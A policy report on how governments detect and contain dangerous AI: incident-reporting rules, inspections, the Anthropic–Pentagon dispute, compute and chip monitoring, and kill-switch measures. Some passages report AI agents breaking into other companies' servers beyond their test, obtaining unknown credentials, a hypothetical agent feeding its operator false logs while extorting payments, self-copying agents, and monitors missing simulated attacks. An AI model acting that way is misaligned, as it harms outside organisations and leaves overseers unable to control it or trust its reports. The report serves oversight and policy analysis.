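The EU and California already require AI companies to report incidents, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU defines a serious incident as one that involves death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

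| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, since August 2025) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own, but the act's fines still apply |
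| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
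| US AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days | Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress of the gravest | None while it remains a bill |

The fixed EU deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, and not from Article 55, as press reports sometimes say. OpenAI has signed the code, which weakens its complaint that no standard exists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. Still, OpenAI has a point. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly a serious cybersecurity breach or a serious harm.

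The American triggers for reporting are narrower. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The closest trigger in California's law is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. A company could argue that nobody had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. So a company may not have to tell the state when its model breaks into another company's servers.

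Another weakness is that the code's deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, well within the five days allowed. But by 5 July it had evidence that an intruder held administrator control of an internal server, and its staff had already linked earlier suspicious activity to the hacking test. If that had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office probably could not have stopped the attack in a day, but preparing the report might have prevented it if that had made someone at OpenAI put the May, June and July warnings together.

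It is also doubtful that the EU duty covered the model that did most of the damage, because the duty applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never meant to release this one. The Commission has a firmer basis for applying the duty to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, which was also involved.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act (the member responsible for steering the law), complained that the EU had learned of the July breach from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office could not yet enforce the act in July, and the wiki case was its first chance to do better. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. A report from mid-August would show that the reporting duty gave officials information the public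 lacked, whereas one from 5 September would mean that they had found out from Reuters like everyone else.

Lawmakers could also require companies to report events that could have caused harm but did not, as airlines and pilots do with near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes such events in its definition of an incident. The usual objection is that officials would receive too many reports to handle. It has some force, because OpenAI's review after the breach covered millions of model runs, far more than the Commission's small evaluation unit could read about. A sensible compromise is to require a prompt report whenever a model gets around its controls and reaches an outside system, and a periodic count of lesser events. This rule would have required prompt reports for both DseWiki and RubyGems.

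The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would cover more than the state laws do, because it includes dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as harm. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set a uniform national standard for reporting catastrophic risks. A uniform standard could override the state laws and give companies one set of rules to follow. Whether the public would learn more depends on which events the federal standard required companies to report, since a narrow definition would lock in the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remains in force unless Congress or a court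 overrides it.

### Questions and inspections

Officials can ask a company about incidents without waiting for it to decide that they are reportable. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI in a letter whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. The letter had no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House, which they did in November.

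The European Commission could put the same question to OpenAI under Article 91 of the AI Act, and could fine the company even for an incomplete answer, as Cornelißen explains. An official could write the question in an hour. Such a request is a better tool for events like the wiki, because the official chooses what to ask about and the company cannot use a narrow definition of "serious incident" to avoid disclosure. A company that has not looked can still truthfully answer that it knows of nothing, so a good request would also ask which logs it had searched.

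Inspection gives governments more information, because inspectors can read a company's records themselves. No government has permanent inspectors at a frontier AI company. EU competition officials can make surprise visits to a company's offices, but the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not provide for such visits.

Private researchers carried out the closest thing to an inspection in 2026. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face breach. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

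Critics were less impressed, because OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and left out the separate compromise of its own infrastructure. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI for future access and so has a reason not to press too hard. The investigators still learned more about the agents' behaviour than any public agency is known to have done, but their remit did not cover the wiki, which OpenAI officials reportedly knew about by then. A public inspector with a legal right of entry could have decided what to examine.

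### Employees and complaints

The public might still not know about the wiki without the researchers' discovery and the employees who talked to Reuters. Those employees took a risk. A legal channel can protect them and get the information to somebody who can act on it.

The European Commission runs a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and EU law has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. That protection is of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco. California's SB 53 bans retaliation and, according to TensorFeed, carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. It mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 itself. The wiki may well have been neither, so an employee who reported it might not have been protected. California's general whistleblower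 law would help if the episode broke some other law, but few employees will want to risk their careers on whether it did.

The Commission can also learn of problems through two kinds of complaint. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office alone, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider. These companies may notice before the office does that a model has become less safe or that its documentation is wrong, but they will learn little about the provider's internal tests. RubyGems could not have complained about OpenAI in May, because it did not know that OpenAI was involved.

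### What lawsuits can force into the open

Governments can also use older laws against companies that mislead or harm their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI statute. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which sold "robot lawyer" services, for not testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. It also banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children.

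Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

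A state that wants to prove deception has to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. Investigators can demand internal documents before they sue. Once they have sued, they can question staff under oath and ask the court to order the company to hand over test results, employees' safety warnings, emails between executives and records of conversations. When *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. As far as is publicly known, no agency that tests models has obtained anything on that scale from OpenAI.

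Evidence must be kept until a court asks for it. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, which California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web. A company that destroys records after such a demand risks penalties in court. If a company normally deletes a log after 30 days, an early letter demanding that it keep the log may be more useful than a strong case brought two years later.

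Lawsuits are slow, however, and much of what they uncover never becomes public. Judges can keep trade secrets and private conversations confidential, and a settlement may end the case before anyone presents the documents in court. Lawsuits also depend on somebody noticing a harm. Parents whose child has died know that something went wrong, but the companies Claude broke into were unaware of the break-ins.

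### Banned uses in the EU

The EU bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, companies may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, score them on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or, with narrow exceptions, read employees' emotions at work. On 2 December 2026, a ban also took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to report an incident.

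How a government finds out about misconduct depends on the practice. A woman who discovers a fake nude image of herself can complain, and police can often trace the app that made it. An employee may notice an office camera that reads faces. Manipulation is much harder to spot, because each user sees only their own conversation and may never suspect that a product steers lonely people towards spending more. To detect it, officials would have to demand records of the company's experiments and compare results across many users.

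National authorities have to do much of this work, and many were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervising AI products, according to 高. In the other 19, someone with good evidence of a banned practice might have struggled to find the right official to send it to.

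## How can misuse of AI by governments be detected?

When a government misuses AI against its own people, the officials who should detect it usually work for that same government, though they have some right to see its records. Officials trying to detect a foreign government's dangerous project have no such right, so they depend on what they can observe from outside and what that government agrees to show them.

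### Checks on a government's own use

A police force might use AI to follow journalists without a warrant, or a benefits office might rely on a model that wrongly flags claimants for fraud. People outside the government can't challenge either practice unless they know the system exists. US federal agencies therefore publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, which listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024. A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 also requires an agency to test an AI system and write an impact assessment before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The agency must then monitor the system and give people a way to appeal. However, the agency does the assessment itself, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

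Many public bodies in the EU will have to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, but lawmakers have postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027. The AI Act already has a stricter check on live facial recognition in public places. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first, which is unusual because someone outside the police reviews the case before harm occurs. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results.

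Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, can demand internal documents and report to Congress. They can investigate an AI system that nobody has complained about, which a court cannot do. But the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Two Dutch cases show that detecting misuse depends heavily on whether the public knows about a system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, which combined government records to flag people who might commit benefits fraud, because the state had revealed too little about how it worked. Campaigners knew enough to sue because a published law had authorised it. By contrast, Dutch tax officials began using a self-learning model in 2013 that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Partly with its help, they wrongly accused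 tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It was not until December 2020 that a parliamentary inquiry set out what had happened, and the government resigned the next month.

### National-security exemptions

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. An intelligence service can therefore use live facial recognition without the approval that the act requires the police to get. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but they don't oblige the service to tell anyone that the system exists. If the police later use the same system against ordinary crime, the act applies to that use.

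In the United States, the budget office's rules don't cover "national security systems", which include those for intelligence, code-breaking, weapons and the command of troops. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also don't have to list their individual uses of AI in the public inventory. They have internal rules, which they enforce themselves.

Secrecy can also defeat a lawsuit. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. People affected by an agency's secret use of AI would have the same problem.

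Foreign spies would read a published list of intelligence uses of AI, which is a good reason to keep an assessment of those uses secret but not to skip it. Inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances could read a classified assessment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also restrict by contract what an agency does with its product. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The contract terms allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic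 could not read the scores, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody had told it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

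Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a formal determination followed on 3 March, and an order on 6 March to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, American agencies already buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine those records into a profile of almost anyone.

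Hegseth answered that no vendor should hold a veto over the military. Thayer makes a practical case for this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute. He thinks a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product creates uncertainty for people who depend on it in operations.

Both sides have a point. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its future managers could change its rules. But requiring only that uses be lawful offers little protection where the law is out of date or an agency interprets it in secret. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law.

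Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond first. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason was a lack of trust. At the February meeting, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and not called it unsafe. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

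On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same judges had been reluctant to intervene in April, when they weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

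The fear has some basis, because a developer decides what the next version of its model will refuse to do. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon could test each new version before installing it.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. By then, a fast-tracked migration off Claude was well advanced, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably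 rehear it because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whatever the court decides, other suppliers have seen what can happen when a company refuses, and they may prefer not to ask how agencies use their models. Even a supplier that keeps its limits on use cannot detect breaches on systems it has no view into. A contract would help more if it gave an inspector general access to the prompts and risk scores. The monitoring tool in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, already records those scores.

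### What chips and data centres give away

Providers' logs can expose foreign hackers who use commercial models, but not a state that uses a model it built itself. Such a state still needs chips, electricity and cooling. Sales figures show roughly how many chips a manufacturer has supplied. Local permits may list the capacity of a site's backup generators, a clue to how much power the site will use.

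Satellite images help check what companies and governments announce about their data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so universities and newspapers can do this work, not only spy agencies. The images cannot show the chips, which are indoors.

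Cooling equipment is the best visible clue to what is inside, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, calculates the power available to a site's computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic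 for a building of that size.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers, so Epoch excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings elsewhere on the campus had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

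To find out which buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. Three buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also accounts for local reports that operators in the area had filled only about 76 percent of their racks. That left about 170 megawatts in use.

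The researchers then had to guess which chips were using that power. They matched each building's opening date with Huawei's estimated sales four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. One 910C does about 76 percent as much work as an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

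By Epoch AI's figures, that was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 27 November, so Horinger now has between 2 and 10 percent of its capacity.

The estimate cannot show what the computers are doing. Horinger has a theoretical peak of about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. A training run using all its chips at 40 percent of that speed would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in less than two days, while Epoch's high-resolution images are often months apart. Even daily images would look much the same whether the chips were training a model for cyberattacks or helping millions of people write emails.

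An observer who studies one site can also miss the rest of a project. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Small data centres are easy to overlook, and some large Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

A state can also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much capacity it rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that cloud companies identify their customers for this reason. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American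 technology. A licence requirement would give officials some of the missing records of rented capacity, at least from companies that obeyed it.

Intelligence agencies probably know more than Epoch, because they can intercept messages and recruit people who work inside a site. They may learn more about how a site is used from one well-placed engineer than from any number of photographs.

### Location checks on chips

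American export rules limit which advanced chips companies may sell to China, and smugglers try to evade them. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether someone has moved them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, statements from companies, and "pings", in which the chip sends a signal that gives its location.

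A ping can check a chip's location by timing its reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Smugglers cannot speed up the reply, but they could cheat by extracting the key and putting it in a device near the server. A chip that stops replying may be broken, unplugged or stolen, so someone still has to check in person.

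The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but he took part in the technical discussions he describes.

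*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points to weaknesses in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Inspections are only one of several options, and the text calls them "periodic", so an owner might know when to hide the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by making inspections unannounced, which "periodic" does not rule out.

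The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and expected a final text that month. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. If the committee's version passes, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would show where American chips are but not what they compute, and it would reveal nothing about Horinger, which runs on Huawei's chips.

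### Which promises could another country check?

If governments agreed to limit dangerous AI projects, each would want to know that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical tools did not exist yet, but that access, such as visits to data centres, could often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, all of which a government would have to evade in order to cheat. They include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers.

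| Promise | How others could check it | What the country would have to allow | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| This site has only a certain amount of compute | Satellite images, power records, a count of the chips | Nothing for a rough estimate, a visit for a count | Hidden cooling, a wrong guess about the chips |
| We have no secret data centres | Records of each chip from the factory onwards, images, visits to suspect sites, whistleblowers | Visits to places it has not declared | Many small sites, chips missing from the records |
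| No training run exceeds an agreed size | Devices that record what the chips do, with spot checks | Foreign equipment or inspectors in its data centres | Undeclared chips, tampering with the devices |
| We tested this model before using it widely | A comparison of the tested weights with those on the servers | Access to the servers | Another copy running elsewhere |
| Nobody here uses small models for attacks | No reliable method | Surveillance of ordinary computers | Any private computer |

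Inspectors could check the size of a country's training run by repeating a random sample of it. The country would save a record of each short segment, and the inspectors would re-run some of the segments and compare the results with the records. If the country had falsified 5 percent of the segments, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors could work on a sealed computer inside the country so that the model's weights never left. But this check would not reveal any work done on chips the country had not declared.

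Finding undeclared chips is therefore just as important. Inspectors could check building plans for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. Undeclared chips are harder to find if a developer spreads one training run over many small data centres, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose such a project, because it needs people and chips wherever it runs.

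Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian members of parliament that the world cannot yet verify and enforce limits on AI development, according to the record on openparliament.ca. His institute wants such limits, and he urged governments to build the ability before they need it. The political obstacle may well be larger than the technical one. The United States and China would each have to let inspectors acceptable to the other into the buildings where its companies keep their most valuable model weights, and each would worry that the inspectors were there to steal them.

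Britain wants a broader and probably easier agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact is still only a proposal, and the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, works by consensus. Outsiders could hardly verify a promise of human oversight, because satellite images and chip records cannot show whether an officer reads a model's recommendation before approving it. They could verify a promise of independent checks much more easily, provided the text specified who would do the checking and what the checkers could see.

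## What can be done technically to contain a dangerous model?

To keep control of AI, humans need a way to stop a model that misbehaves, which politicians usually call a kill switch. But a powerful model runs on many computers at once, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine, according to *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026). Many problems also call for something milder than a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend and shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

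### From stronger filters to cutting the power

The table lists the measures from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough estimates, and most assume that whoever has to act is willing and already knows how.

| Measure | Who must act | How fast it can work | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | Provider | Hours for a known attack | Legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones |
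| Removing a tool or ability | Provider, or the customer that connected the tool | Minutes for a tool, weeks for an ability | Work that depends on it |
| Vetted users only | Provider | Hours with a list ready, weeks without one | Access for everyone else, including defenders nobody thought to vet |
| Suspending public access | Provider and any partner that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model |
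| Halting internal use | Developer | Minutes to hours | Research, and any security work the model does |
| Securing or deleting weights | Developer and anyone else with a copy | Hours for the main copies, longer for backups | Any service that uses them, and evidence if the developer deletes them |
| Cutting off cloud service | Cloud company | Minutes to hours once it knows the account | Everything else on the account |
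| Cutting network or power | Data centre operator, network companies, utility | Minutes at the site, days or longer through a court | Other customers in the building or region |

Filters and standing instructions can greatly reduce a model's dangerous behavior. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that lacked the protections on the models its customers use. OpenAI later found that, in the same hacking exercise, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A large company would still have many incidents. If one run in a hundred had gone wrong before, a million runs would now produce about 100 incidents instead of 10,000.

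Taking away an agent's browser or passwords prevents many kinds of harm while still letting the model answer questions. Scribner describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account. But an operator can only block credentials it knows about, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents have already obtained and used credentials unknown to the people running them. Removing an ability from the model itself takes longer, because the developer has to retrain the model and then test whether the ability is gone.

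Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted users before any general release. Imposing such a restriction during an emergency is much harder, because the provider may have to work out which of its millions of customers are hospitals. Suspending the model avoids that problem by cutting off everyone, as in the US shutdown of two models in June 2026.

Suspending public access to a model doesn't stop the developer's own staff and automated tests from using it. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is the best public example of a halt to internal work. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards and penalises a model's answers, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company's largest planned run would stay on hold while it checked its safeguards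 on smaller ones. Many research projects involving hacking or its Astra model were still on hold on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement, because in June the staff on call looked at an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

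That plan depends on how much the monitors catch. Scribner reports that Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. The monitors caught eight attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten runs, so an automatic shutdown would never have started for those 20.

Halting a model can also weaken its developer's defences, because AI developers use their own models to search logs and review alerts. The developer needs another model, or enough people, to take over that work.

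After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. Deleting them would have removed the risk of theft, but investigators could no longer have rerun the model to learn why it behaved as it did. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 for this purpose. Quarantine is therefore usually better than deletion, unless thieves already seem to be inside the system.

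If the developer cannot or will not act, somebody who controls the machines has to. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", because someone at the site can unplug a cable. Cutting the power from outside is much harder. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A utility can't switch off the backup generators, though an operator in the building can. To cut the network, outsiders have to find every connection, and many companies may control them. If these companies refuse, the authorities probably need a court order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that no US official could currently cut a runaway system's power both quickly and lawfully.

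### Which measures work on which models?

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen or runaway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, tool limits and vetting | Yes | Only at hosting companies that cooperate | No |
| Suspending access | Yes | At cooperating download sites and hosts | No |
| Halting internal use, securing weights | Yes | Only for unpublished versions | Only to prevent further theft or escape |
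| Cutting off cloud service | Yes | Against misusers the cloud company can identify | If somebody finds the account |
| Cutting network or power | Yes, but rarely necessary | At known sites only | If somebody finds every site |
| Protecting likely targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The provider of a hosted model can use the full range of containment measures, starting with the mildest, and can reverse most of them if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

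Once a developer has published the weights, most measures depend on other companies. In August 2026, officials and AI executives were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A restriction could lead American download sites and cloud companies to drop a model. It would probably inconvenience banks more than criminals, because banks would comply while criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

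If a person or state steals a model, police, sanctions or diplomacy may have some effect. But a runaway agent's operator may not know that anything is wrong. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while giving the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the firm's version, and nobody has a complete list of the accounts the agent has created. The data centre's operator could still stop the agent once somebody worked out where it was running.

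Such a copy may be hard to find. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a copy could be in any of many small buildings, as well as in the giant ones visible in satellite images.

Speed matters even more if an agent can copy itself. Suppose each copy starts one new copy every ten days, and investigators can find and close 20 copies a day. If they start at 100 copies, which add ten a day, they will eventually close them all. If they start at 300, which add 30 a day, the number will keep growing. The turning point is 200 copies, so a week's wait for a court order could determine whether they succeed. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

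### RAND's assessment of global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. It assesses three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

The most destructive is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer assumes that one detonation exposes about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so to cover a tenth of it would take

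15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

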